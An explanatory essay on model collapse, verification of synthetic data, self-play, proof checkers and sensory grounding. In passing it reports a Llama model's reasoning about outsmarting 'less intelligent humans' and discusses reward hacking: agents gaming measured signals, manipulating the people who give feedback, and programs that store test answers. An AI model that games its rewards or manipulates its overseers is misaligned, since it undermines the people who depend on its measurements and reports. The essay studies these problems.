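Schaeffer and colleagues use the case where data accumulates to show that whether a model has collapsed depends on the definition. The error rises by 64%, which is collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to rise without limit.

In an idealized model that copies frequencies exactly, accumulation also protects rare facts. The three letters about the cellar stay in the training data permanently, so mentions never reach zero. The missing glasses suggest that real networks are less reliable, since they can neglect a detail that is still in their data. As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, research hasn't yet connected the loss of rare cases to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. (Schaeffer and one coauthor, Sanmi Koyejo, worked on both papers.)

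### Errors that still read well

The text samples from these experiments suggest that models stop making sense before they stop writing grammatically. Shumailov and colleagues gave OPT a passage about medieval church towers. The model trained on real text continued with a church from the eighteenth century "which dates from the late 19th century". The next generation wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. In a third-generation story from the TinyStories chain with replacement, a mother explains why golf sounds special by talking about a "line of lumber". Her sentences are grammatical but make no sense. Another story, from the eighth generation, contains made-up words such as "possibilitant".

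These are a few selected samples from weak models, and the first OPT model was already getting dates wrong. But the table of lost mentions would lead us to expect this order, with facts lost before grammar. A rule of grammar appears in thousands of sentences, so it is very unlikely to disappear by chance, whereas a particular date may appear only once or twice. Broken grammar would also raise perplexity more than false dates would, because it affects many tokens and a wrong date affects only a few. A developer who watched only the average error could therefore miss the loss of facts while the text still read well.

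### When keeping the old data isn't enough

The limit of 1.64 assumes that errors are random and tend to cancel out. Suppose instead that every model's output is slightly wrong in the same direction, by an amount *b*. The accumulated data then shifts by *b*/2 when the second batch arrives, by *b*/3 when the third arrives, and so on. The total shift is about 1.9*b* after ten batches and 6.5*b* after a thousand, and it never stops growing. (This is our own arithmetic for a model that simply reproduces the average of its data.)

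The way models produce text can introduce this kind of error. Developers often adjust a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probability pᵢ of each outcome to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one of two possible outcomes has a probability of 10%, it then comes up only 1.2% of the time. If each generation of models learns from output sampled at 0.5, rare outcomes become rarer every time.

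*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of a training loop in which data accumulates but no new human data arrives. With high probability, the model eventually comes close to either producing the same outcome every time or giving every outcome the same probability. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not see this at a sampling temperature of 0.3, but they trained only a few generations of models, and the drift slows as data accumulates.

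Errors that different developers' models share could have a similar effect on the web as a whole. If the errors were independent, text from many models would partly correct them. But Soofi S and Motif 3 both learned from NVIDIA's published collection, so they may share some errors. Schaeffer and colleagues consider loss of diversity a problem that is already happening, although they think catastrophic collapse is unlikely.

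Accumulation can also fail if a model is too sensitive to individual data points. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. It proves that, under certain conditions, accumulation keeps a model close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. The most important condition is smoothness, meaning a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the model's probabilities. Each batch must also be large enough, though the required size grows only slowly with the number of generations.

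They then constructed an example that isn't smooth. The true data consists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also place some probability between 2 and 3, part of it in an adjustable spike that becomes extremely narrow as its weight grows. After training on *n* real numbers, the first model is nearly perfect but puts a probability of about 1/(4*n*) between 2 and 3. When it generates *n* numbers, the chance that at least one falls there is roughly one in five, however large *n* is. If one does, the second model centers the spike on it, because doing so makes that number enormously probable. That single generated number then outweighs all the real ones, even though they are still in the training data.

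Barzilai and Shamir call this example artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. In practice, though, developers may not be able to train on all the accumulated data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error also seems to stabilize when each model trains on a fixed-size sample of that data, but no theorem guarantees this.

### Why estimates drift until they stick

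Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, derived equations for what happens in a loop that replaces its data every round. *Physical Review Letters* published a version with a fourth author, di Sarra, on May 14, 2026, according to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*. The theory covers exponential families, a class of probability models that includes coin flips, the bell curve and the Poisson distribution. Such a model gives an outcome *s* the probability

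f(s|θ) = exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …) / Z(θ)

Here each φ is a quantity measured on the outcome, the θs are the parameters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Maximum likelihood sets the parameters so that the model's average of each φ equals its average in the data. For a coin, this means setting the probability of heads to the share of heads in the data.

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60% and generates 1,000 flips. The share of heads will be 60% on average, but it will typically differ from that by about 1.5 percentage points. If it comes out at 61.5%, the next model trained on those flips will learn 61.5% as the probability of heads. Each model's expected estimate equals the previous model's estimate (the sequence is a martingale), so nothing pulls the estimate back to 60%.

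The estimated chance of heads keeps drifting until it reaches 0% or 100%. A model that has seen only heads never generates tails, so the estimate stays at 100%. The chance of ending there equals the starting value, 60%. The coin from the last section was only slightly biased, but this loop would always end with a coin that lands the same way every time.

With 1,000 flips per round, the variance of a single flip halves, on average, about every 690 rounds, and with a billion flips, about every 690 million rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar calculation for data with many possible outcomes and conclude that, at the scale of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But that calculation is about losing nearly all variety, and a fact with three mentions has about a 60% chance of disappearing within ten rounds of replacement, however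 large the data set is.

### What one real data point can do

Jangjoo and colleagues then added *m* data points from an outside source in every round, alongside a much larger number M of generated ones. If *q* is the outside source's distribution, the model eventually moves among different parameter values with long-run probabilities proportional to

exp(−2m · KL(q‖θ))

KL(q‖θ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra penalty for predicting data from *q* with the model instead of with *q* itself. It is zero when the model matches *q* and grows as they become more different. The formula gives more weight to parameters close to the truth, and this effect strengthens as *m* increases. In several of these simple models, *m* = 1 is enough to prevent collapse.

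The formula doesn't include M, the number of generated points. More generated data makes each random step smaller, but it also reduces the influence of the real points, and in the long run the two effects cancel.

A model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. Suppose the river floods the quay on an average of five days a year, and the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. In every round, the model learns from *m* real years and a huge number of generated ones. According to Jangjoo and colleagues' formula for this case, its estimate of the average eventually follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 5 and a variance of 5/(2*m*). With one real year per round, the standard deviation is about 1.6 days, or 32% of the mean.

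A rarer event needs much more real data for the same accuracy. The table compares the high-water days with a flood that comes once in twenty years, or 0.05 times a year. (The percentages are our arithmetic from the gamma result.)

| Real years per round | Typical error for high-water days | Typical error for the rare flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 316% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 32% |
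| 10,000 | 0.3% | 3.2% |

Averaging 2*m* real years directly would also give a variance of 5/(2*m*). The model is therefore only as accurate as an estimate from two rounds' worth of real data, no matter how many rounds are run or how much data is generated.

News reports described the result as showing that a single human data point prevents collapse, but in the theory the outside points arrive in every round. A loop could reuse one old year instead. If that year happened to have nine high-water days, the model would hover around nine indefinitely. If it had none, the estimate could stick at zero. A large archive would be much safer, since reusing 10,000 old years in every round would keep the model close to their average. In this theory, preventing collapse therefore requires real data in every round but not new real data. (An archive also goes out of date, but that is a separate problem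 from collapse.)

A training loop can avoid collapse without outside data. Jangjoo and colleagues show that a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values, can keep the estimates from getting stuck in some models, although it fails in the Poisson case. When a prior alone prevents this, the long-run distribution depends only on the prior. The model keeps its variety but eventually loses all information from its original data. The absence of collapse is therefore not evidence that a model still represents the world.

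Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports that the researchers also found evidence of the effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. Roudi told Live Science that the next step is to test it on larger, more complex models.

### How much real data a loop needs

Marchi and colleagues argue that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work had implied. In their theory, data accumulates, and each round adds human and generated data in a fixed ratio μ, where μ = 1 means equal amounts.

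Their reason is that the earlier analysis measured the difference between probability distributions in a misleading way. Imagine 10,000 possible outcomes. One model spreads its probability evenly over half of them, and another spreads it evenly over the other half. The models never produce the same outcome, yet the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists of probabilities is only 0.02. A guarantee that a model stays within 0.02 of the human distribution would therefore guarantee very little. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher–Rao distance instead:

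d(p, q) = arccos(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

For these two models, the measure equals π/2, its maximum, regardless of how many outcomes there are. To keep the error small by this measure, the proof requires a human share that rises steeply with the number of possible outcomes.

The theorem gives an amount of human data that is sufficient, but it doesn't show that a model with less will collapse. At a temperature of 1 with no training error, and with the rarest outcome at a human probability of 1%, the theorem asks for more than 20,000 human data points for every generated one. Yet in that situation their own equation returns the model to the human distribution for any positive μ. (Both results are our calculations from their formulas.)

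The equation is more informative than the threshold. When there is no other training error, it settles where

θₑ − θ₀ = (τ(θₑ) − θₑ) / μ

Here θ₀ is the human distribution, θₑ is the model's final distribution, and τ is the change that temperature makes. The right-hand side is the distortion added in each round, divided by the ratio of human to generated data. If a tenth of human letters mention the cellar, models write at a temperature of 0.5, and there is one human letter for every ten generated ones, the share of the model's letters that mention the cellar settles at about 0.9%. With equal numbers it settles at 5.1%, and with ten human letters for every generated one at 9.2%.

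This helps reconcile the two theories. Jangjoo and colleagues mainly analyze random errors, which depend on the number of real data points but not on the amount of generated data. When every model errs in the same direction, the ratio of generated to real data matters in their kind of loop too. Suppose each round uses 10 real years and 1,000 generated ones, and the generated years have 0.02 too many high-water days on average. The long-run estimate is too high by 0.02 × 1,000/10, or two days a year. Doubling the generated data would double that error. Language models probably make both kinds of error, so a few real data points per round are unlikely to be enough.

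Marchi and colleagues call the outside data "human" but note that it can be any data from a fixed external distribution. Jangjoo and colleagues also allow any outside source. Human data therefore has no special role in either theory, and the river gauge would serve as well as residents' letters for facts about water levels.

The ratios in published training recipes are much higher than the ones that cause severe losses in these examples. Synthetic text made up about two fifths of Trinity Large's mixture. If every generation repeated that proportion and the rest were new human text, μ would be 1.5, and the share of letters about the cellar would settle at about 6%. Trinity's synthetic text was mostly reworded human writing, which should lose less than text a model writes freely. But the other three fifths may have included model-written web pages, which would make the true ratio lower.

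## Checking against the world without people

Premise 2 of the argument says that a language model is connected to real things only through data that people produced from experience. If a river gauge can keep a training loop from collapsing as well as residents' letters can, that premise is in doubt. One way to test it is to examine what the result depends on when a machine checks generated data.

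### How a filter adds information

A model generates many candidate answers, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model trains on the accepted ones. The model writes every word of this training data, so any new information must come from the verifier's choice of which answers to keep.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a checker passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers it passes 285 right ones and 35 wrong ones, so 89% of what it passes is right. The table compares this checker with a laxer one, and with one that shares the model's blind spots and so passes right and wrong answers alike. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

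| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Kept out of 1,000 | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 320 | 89% |
| 95% | 30% | 495 | 58% |
| 95% | 95% | 950 | 30% |

The ratio between the checker's two pass rates determines what share of the accepted answers are right. Here the checker passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 19, from 3 to 7 to 57 to 7. A harsher checker that passed 9.5% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones would leave an equally pure set a tenth of the size. Harder questions need a higher ratio to reach the same purity. If only one answer in eleven is right to begin with, a ratio of 19 still leaves about a third of the accepted answers wrong.

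Finding out for certain whether one of the original answers is right takes 0.88 bits of information on average. The strict checker's verdict supplies 0.62 bits, the laxer checker's supplies 0.30, and the verdict of the checker with the shared blind spots supplies none. The gains from the first two are consistent with the data processing inequality, because a verdict that depends on the world brings in information from outside the original training data.

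*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) shows the effect in transformers that learned arithmetic. The researchers had one model generate 10 million examples, 50 times as many as in its own training set, and trained a new model on them. Without a check, the new model did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, which compared each answer with the correct solution, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook its generator when the verifier's quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect, so a fairly poor verifier was enough for one round.

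### Where repeated filtering leads

If the checker's mistakes were random, a second round with the same checker would raise the share of right answers from 89% to over 99%. But a checker often repeats its mistakes. If it always repeats them, it will pass all of the retrained model's wrong answers, and the share will stay at 89%.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out where many such rounds lead. The verifier in their theory has its own estimate of the truth, which they call its "knowledge center", and it accepts any data point that lies close enough to what this estimate predicts. They proved for linear regression that filtering and retraining can pull a model steadily toward the verifier's estimate. After *k* rounds, the expected squared distance between the two is at most

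ρ^(2k) × (squared distance at the start) + noise

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and the noise fades if the batches keep growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point.

For example, suppose a river averages 5 high-water days a year, the model's first estimate is 3, and the verifier's estimate is 6. If each round closes 30% of the gap between them, the model's estimate rises to 3.9, then 4.5, then 5.0. The next round raises it above the true average, to 5.3, and further rounds bring it closer to 6. Nobody could tell when to stop without independent data on the river.

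Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, had a second network, the verifier, score its output for realism, and retrained the generator on the top-scoring 10% of images for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator had an error of 21.17 on a common measure of image quality, compared with 17.56 for one trained on 60,000 real images. Its verifier had also learned from 60,000 real images, however, so the result depended on far more than 500. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

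The MNIST verifier also rejected too many images of the kinds that the generator drew poorly. So a filter can make a model's output more accurate while making rare cases rarer, and it can't restore a case that the model never produces. For example, if no generated letter mentions the mill's cellar, checking the letters can't add it.

In another experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the researchers kept those that shared the most words with the data set's reference summaries. Test scores rose over the first several of 15 rounds and then leveled off. These results support the theory, but they provide little evidence about whether models can do without people, because people wrote both the digits and the reference summaries. A test of premise 2 needs a verifier that doesn't rely on human data.

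### Game rules and running programs

The best-known early case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. The program played board games against itself (self-play), searched for better moves than its network would have picked, and trained the network on those moves and on who won. People had invented the games, but the winner depended only on the moves and the rules. Games are an unusually favorable case because their rules define everything the program has to get right.

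Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried something similar for reasoning in general, with the programming language Python in place of the rules of a game. A single language model both invented the tasks and solved them. Each task involved a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For a program that doubles a number and adds 1, the model might have to work out that an input of 3 gives 7, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs.

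Python checks both the tasks the model proposes and the answers it gives. When the model proposes a program and an input, the system runs them twice and discards the task if the program crashes or gives two different results. It also bans certain packages that could harm the computer. When the model answers, Python runs the program again to check whether the answer fits. A correct answer gets a reward of 1. The reward for proposing a task is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the model's success rate on it, except that tasks it always or never solves get 0. A task it solves once in eight attempts therefore gets 7/8.

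The researchers supplied one example to start the process, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that the model could have started without it. They then tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems that people had written. The scores below average the two subjects:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
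| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable model trained on problems people collected, which scored 48.6. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it trained only on coding tasks. The method didn't always give the best results. Several models trained on human mathematics problems did better in mathematics, the best at 45.8, and a Llama model trained on human problems reached 20.5.

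"Absolute zero" also describes only the last stage of training. All four models had already been pretrained, and their gains varied widely, from 3 points for Llama to 13 for the largest Qwen model. This would make sense if self-play mainly develops abilities that models already have from pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that a pretrained model can improve at reasoning without further human data, but it didn't test whether a model could reach the same level without any human data.

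Running Python code also gives the model only a limited kind of information. The results show what follows from a program, which saves the model computation that it might not manage alone (a gain of the kind that epiplexity measures). They also show a few facts that could have been otherwise, such as that Python's whole-number division of −7 by 2 gives −4, where some other languages give −3. But the model could not learn what happened in last March's flood by running programs about floods, however many it ran.

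### Proof checkers

People take a long time to check long mathematical proofs. Speaking about training models to write such proofs, the mathematician Terence Tao said, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) likewise says that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

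Lean, a programming language for mathematics, offers a way around this. An author writes the definitions and steps of a proof in Lean. As Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains, a computer then verifies that the conclusion follows from the premises and rules. The resulting proofs can serve as training data. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), participant Justin Asher recalls that research groups used to generate large amounts of Lean text, check it automatically and train on it, much as AlphaZero learned Go.

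In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which give some idea of what happens with and without such a check. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The company released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and warned that some results without a Lean version could contain flaws.

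OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised another 14. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about serious errors among the unchecked majority. Lean should catch mistakes like a sign error, but only if someone has translated the argument into Lean.

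The translation can also introduce errors. Suppose someone defines a prime in Lean as a positive whole number divisible only by 1 and itself. The definition sounds right but includes 1, so Lean would accept a proof that some prime is smaller than 2. Every step of the proof would be valid, but the theorem would not be about primes as mathematicians understand them.

OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, followed by 17 hours of formalization and verification. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the computer-checked Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, in which case the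 computer verified a different proof from the one mathematicians were reading.

People still do much of the work of translating between ordinary language and Lean. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments, while the company's staff helped formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted insists on human understanding and collective verification even when machines produce the proofs. This is reasonable for mathematics as a shared activity, but whether a theorem follows from its premises doesn't depend on anyone understanding it, and a correct definition doesn't go out of date.

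### Simulators and the gap to reality

A physics simulator can produce events instead of proofs, far faster and at lower cost than staging them in the world. How much a model learns about the world from these events depends on how accurate the simulator is. The simulated orbits in Vafa and colleagues' experiment were almost exact because Newton's law describes planets extremely well, but wet stone and worn rubber are much harder to describe.

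A robot that pushes crates along a quay shows the problem. If it lets go of a crate moving at speed *v*, the crate slides a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where *g* is the strength of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared, and μ measures friction. The simulator's builders set μ to 0.5. At 2 meters per second the simulated crate stops after 41 centimeters, so the robot learns to let go 41 centimeters before the mark. On the real quay, which is wet, μ is 0.3. The crate slides 68 centimeters and overshoots by 27. (The example is illustrative.) More practice in the simulator won't help, since every simulated slide agrees with the wrong value.

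Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. One common remedy is to vary the simulator's settings at random so the robot learns behavior that works across a range of conditions. If μ varies between 0.2 and 0.6, the crate stops anywhere between 34 and 102 centimeters, and a robot that can see the crate can learn to watch it and correct its push. This works only for the settings the builders thought to vary. If the real quay also slopes toward the water but every simulated quay is level, the robot has had no practice with slopes.

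The other remedy is to measure a real slide. A single slide of 68 centimeters from a known speed is enough to work out that μ is about 0.3, which no number of simulated slides could have revealed. A camera and a clock can take that measurement, so the correction requires contact with the quay but not with anyone's experience of it. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulators and the real world as later environments for their method, in place of Python. The change would be larger than it sounds, because Python's result for a program is correct by definition, while a simulator's result depends on how well its builders modeled the quay.

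### Sensors and laboratories

A gauge under the bridge provides facts that a model could not get by reasoning alone. Its readings also let a model apply what people wrote in the past to new events. Suppose a resident's letter from 2014 says that the water reaches the church steps whenever the gauge passes 4.0 meters. A model with the letter and live gauge readings can tell each spring whether the steps flooded, without any newer letters.

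Then the town builds its flood wall. When the gauge reads 4.2, the model still reports a flood, although the steps are dry. Its information about the river is current, but the relationship between the river's level and flooding at the steps has changed, and a gauge in the river can't detect that. A sensor on the steps could, but someone would have to think of putting one there.

Premise 2 is therefore false for water levels, as it is for chess and the behavior of programs. A weaker version is more plausible. People usually connect an instrument's readings to the words a model uses to describe the world, and they decide which instruments to build. Whether people must keep making these connections depends on how often the connections change and whether another instrument can detect the change.

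An automated laboratory adds the ability to intervene. A model proposes a recipe for a new material, robots mix and heat the ingredients, an instrument analyzes the product, and the result becomes training data. Intervening can settle questions that observation alone can't. The letters might show that the baker's cellar floods whenever the mill's sluice is shut, but heavy rain could cause both. Shutting the sluice on a dry day would show which explanation is right.

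Instrument readings still need interpreting, and the interpretation can be wrong. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made dozens of new compounds. Other chemists disputed this, partly because they thought its automated analysis of X-ray data had misidentified many of the products. The laboratory was in contact with the world, since its robots had physically mixed and heated the powders. But an analysis program that misinterprets X-ray data can still accept wrong answers, and a model trained on its results will move toward its mistakes, as in Yi and colleagues' theory.

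### The era of experience

In their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), the computer scientists David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton proposed extending this approach to AI in general. By experience they mean the data an agent gathers by acting in an environment and observing what happens, not subjective experience. They argue that AI can't learn much beyond what people already know by imitating them, so agents should learn over long periods from the consequences of their actions, with rewards that come from the environment, such as a measured heart rate or an exam result.

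Silver and Sutton's main complaint about current training is that human raters score a plan before anyone has tried it. The model then learns what the raters expect to work and can't discover a plan that works better than they would have believed. If raters find a wall of sandbags more convincing than a drainage ditch, the model will recommend sandbags even where the ditch would keep the water out. Silver and Sutton still allow people in the environment, however. Someone who says how a cake tasted after eating it is reporting a consequence, which is the kind of human feedback they want.

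The results from Zhao and colleagues support only part of the essay, although their paper ends by welcoming readers to this new era. Python can check a program in moments, and a bad program does no harm. But the consequences of a flood wall may take thirty years to appear, and a town can't build a hundred bad walls to train a model. Where real trials are slow or dangerous, an agent has to rely on simulators or on records of what happened to people, so what it can learn is limited by those sources.

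Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, objected in 2025 that Silver and Sutton's essay doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reward. A very capable agent that learns to raise a measured signal may do so in ways nobody wanted, including by manipulating the people whose reports feed into it. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward in response to what users say, but Byrnes argues that the agent could influence this adjustment too. An agent that games a heart-rate monitor may still understand the monitor very well, so the objection doesn't count against environmental feedback as a source of facts. It does mean that an agent can track a measurement closely without tracking what people care about.

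### Passing the test without meeting its purpose

Much smaller systems have the same difficulty. Suppose a model must write a program that squares numbers, and the test checks only that 1 gives 1, 2 gives 4, and 3 gives 9. A program that just stores those three answers will pass. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by showing the model half of the input-output pairs and testing it on the rest, so a program that stores the pairs it was shown fails on a hidden input such as 4. But if every hidden input is also positive, a program that gets negative numbers wrong will still pass.

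A verifier also has no effect on anything it doesn't examine. During Zhao and colleagues' training, the Llama model wrote in its reasoning about an aim to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". The reward depended on the answer and its format, so it didn't directly discourage or encourage such a passage. Similarly, a model trained on readings from a river gauge learns whatever the gauge records. If silt jams the float at 2.0 meters, a model that predicts a constant 2.0 gets the highest score, even if the river has flooded the streets.

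Someone also had to choose the gauge, the language and the axioms, but models can generate some of the tests themselves. Zhao and colleagues' model set its own exercises, and Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of the problems it solved. The company hasn't commented on this. Tests that a model generates still need something that can check the answers. Yi and colleagues note that many important kinds of training, such as open-ended writing, have no reliable reward of this sort.

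Much of what a model says about a town falls into that group. Some of it could once be checked but no longer can, such as what the miller told the council on the night of the flood, if nobody recorded it. Other questions need evidence from people. A float under the bridge can't register which of the two bridges residents call "the Widow", or what it was like to stand in a dark kitchen while the water rose.

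## Perception and felt experience

A model can learn to describe a flooded kitchen without having felt cold water. Philosophers have long argued about what such a learner would still be missing, using the example of a person who has read everything about color but never seen any.

### What Mary learns

In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined a scientist named Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, how the eye and brain respond to them, and why people then say "red". One day she walks out and sees a tomato. Jackson's argument can be set out in three premises:

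1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about color vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact that she didn't know before.

Jackson concluded that some facts about color vision are not physical facts, and he used this to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He later gave up the argument. For a language model, whether physicalism is true matters less than whether Mary could have gained from more reading what she gained by leaving her black-and-white room.

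Daniel Dennett rejected the second premise. He thought that nobody can really imagine knowing every physical fact, and that a Mary who did know them all would learn nothing from seeing the tomato. He argued that she could even tell a banana was the wrong color if someone handed her a blue one. Dennett may be right about that Mary, but no AI model knows every physical fact.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow rejected the third premise. On their view, Mary gains the abilities to recognize, remember and imagine red, much as someone who has read about swimming gains an ability by learning to swim. One objection is that a person looking at a precise shade knows what it looks like at that moment, even if she couldn't imagine it later or distinguish it from similar shades. Knowing what a color is like therefore seems to involve more than lasting abilities.

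Others, including Brian Loar, argued that Mary acquires a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Someone can know a lot about the evening star and the morning star without realizing that both are Venus. Similarly, Mary already knew about the brain state people are in when they see red, but only under its scientific description. After seeing red herself, she can also think of it as "this experience". Critics reply that the two names for Venus pick it out by different features, its place in the evening sky and its place in the morning sky. If "this experience" also picks out the brain state by some feature, Mary seems to have been missing a fact about that feature. Loar answered that a concept of one's own experience picks it out directly.

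Lewis and Loar disagree about what Mary gains, but on both accounts she normally gets it by seeing red, and another book wouldn't have helped, whether a person or a model had written it.

### Thinkers without senses

Mary could hear, touch and see shades of gray, but a model trained only on text has no senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the view, held by some philosophers, that a system can't think unless it has at some time had the capacity to sense.

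Chalmers asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a precursor, a floating man who comes into existence in midair, sees and touches nothing, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers's pure thinker starts with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing about this seems incoherent, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless someone finds a specific reason why it isn't.

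Chalmers then considers possible reasons. One is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory material. He accepts this for "red" but finds it much less plausible for "two", and he thinks current cognitive science supports him. Another is that thoughts get their content from the thinker's surroundings. Putnam's two planets suggest that this is true of "water", but again it is not obviously true of "two".

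A pure thinker would have a narrow mental life. It could think about logic, numbers, causes and itself, and speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud". It also couldn't think of Barack Obama by name, because nothing would connect it to him. If it could exchange text with people, it would acquire the concepts "Obama" and "water" from how they use the words. It would still only half understand "red", as Mary did.

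The argument's weakest step is from conceivable to possible. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible because hydrogen is part of what water is. Thinking may also have a hidden nature that involves sensing, in which case the imagined being does something that only resembles thinking. Chalmers replies that science offers no good candidate for such a nature, and that a being with this near-thinking would be on a par with us anyway. But the scientific evidence comes from people who have all had senses. An adult brain may store "two" in a form unrelated to sight or touch, yet have needed years of handling objects to develop it. Chalmers himself thinks that a human born with no senses would very likely never learn to think. He can fairly say that this is a fact about human development and not about thought in general, but his conclusion then depends mostly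 on what we can imagine.

Chalmers's argument doesn't answer Harnad's objection that it feels like something to understand a sentence such as "The cat is on the mat", and that ChatGPT lacks this feeling. Chalmers imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, with an experience of thinking. So even if he is right that a thinker can do without senses, it may still need some kind of experience. He says explicitly that he isn't arguing that language models think.

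### What people born blind know about color

John Locke supposed that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would lack any deeper understanding of color. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested a version of this idea. Twenty people born blind and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and color, and did some related tasks. The groups agreed fairly well on everything except color.

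If blind people learned about appearance mainly from descriptions, they should know color especially well, because sighted people found it easiest to put into words. The blind participants' mistakes suggest instead that they worked out much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. For example, they tended to give bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Such reasoning has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

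A follow-up study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), separated knowing color facts from understanding color. According to its abstract, reprinted in Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign, but they reasoned about color in much the same way. For example, they understood that two bananas are probably the same color, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). The arbitrary facts turned out to be harder to pick up than the understanding, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke thought.

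Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, put the same question to a language model. They asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, in which bright colors served the purpose of only one object. The table gives the agreement between groups as a correlation, which is 1 when two groups rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. (The two columns average the answers differently, so only figures within a column are comparable.)

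| Groups compared | All 60 objects | Difference within each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted and sighted | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
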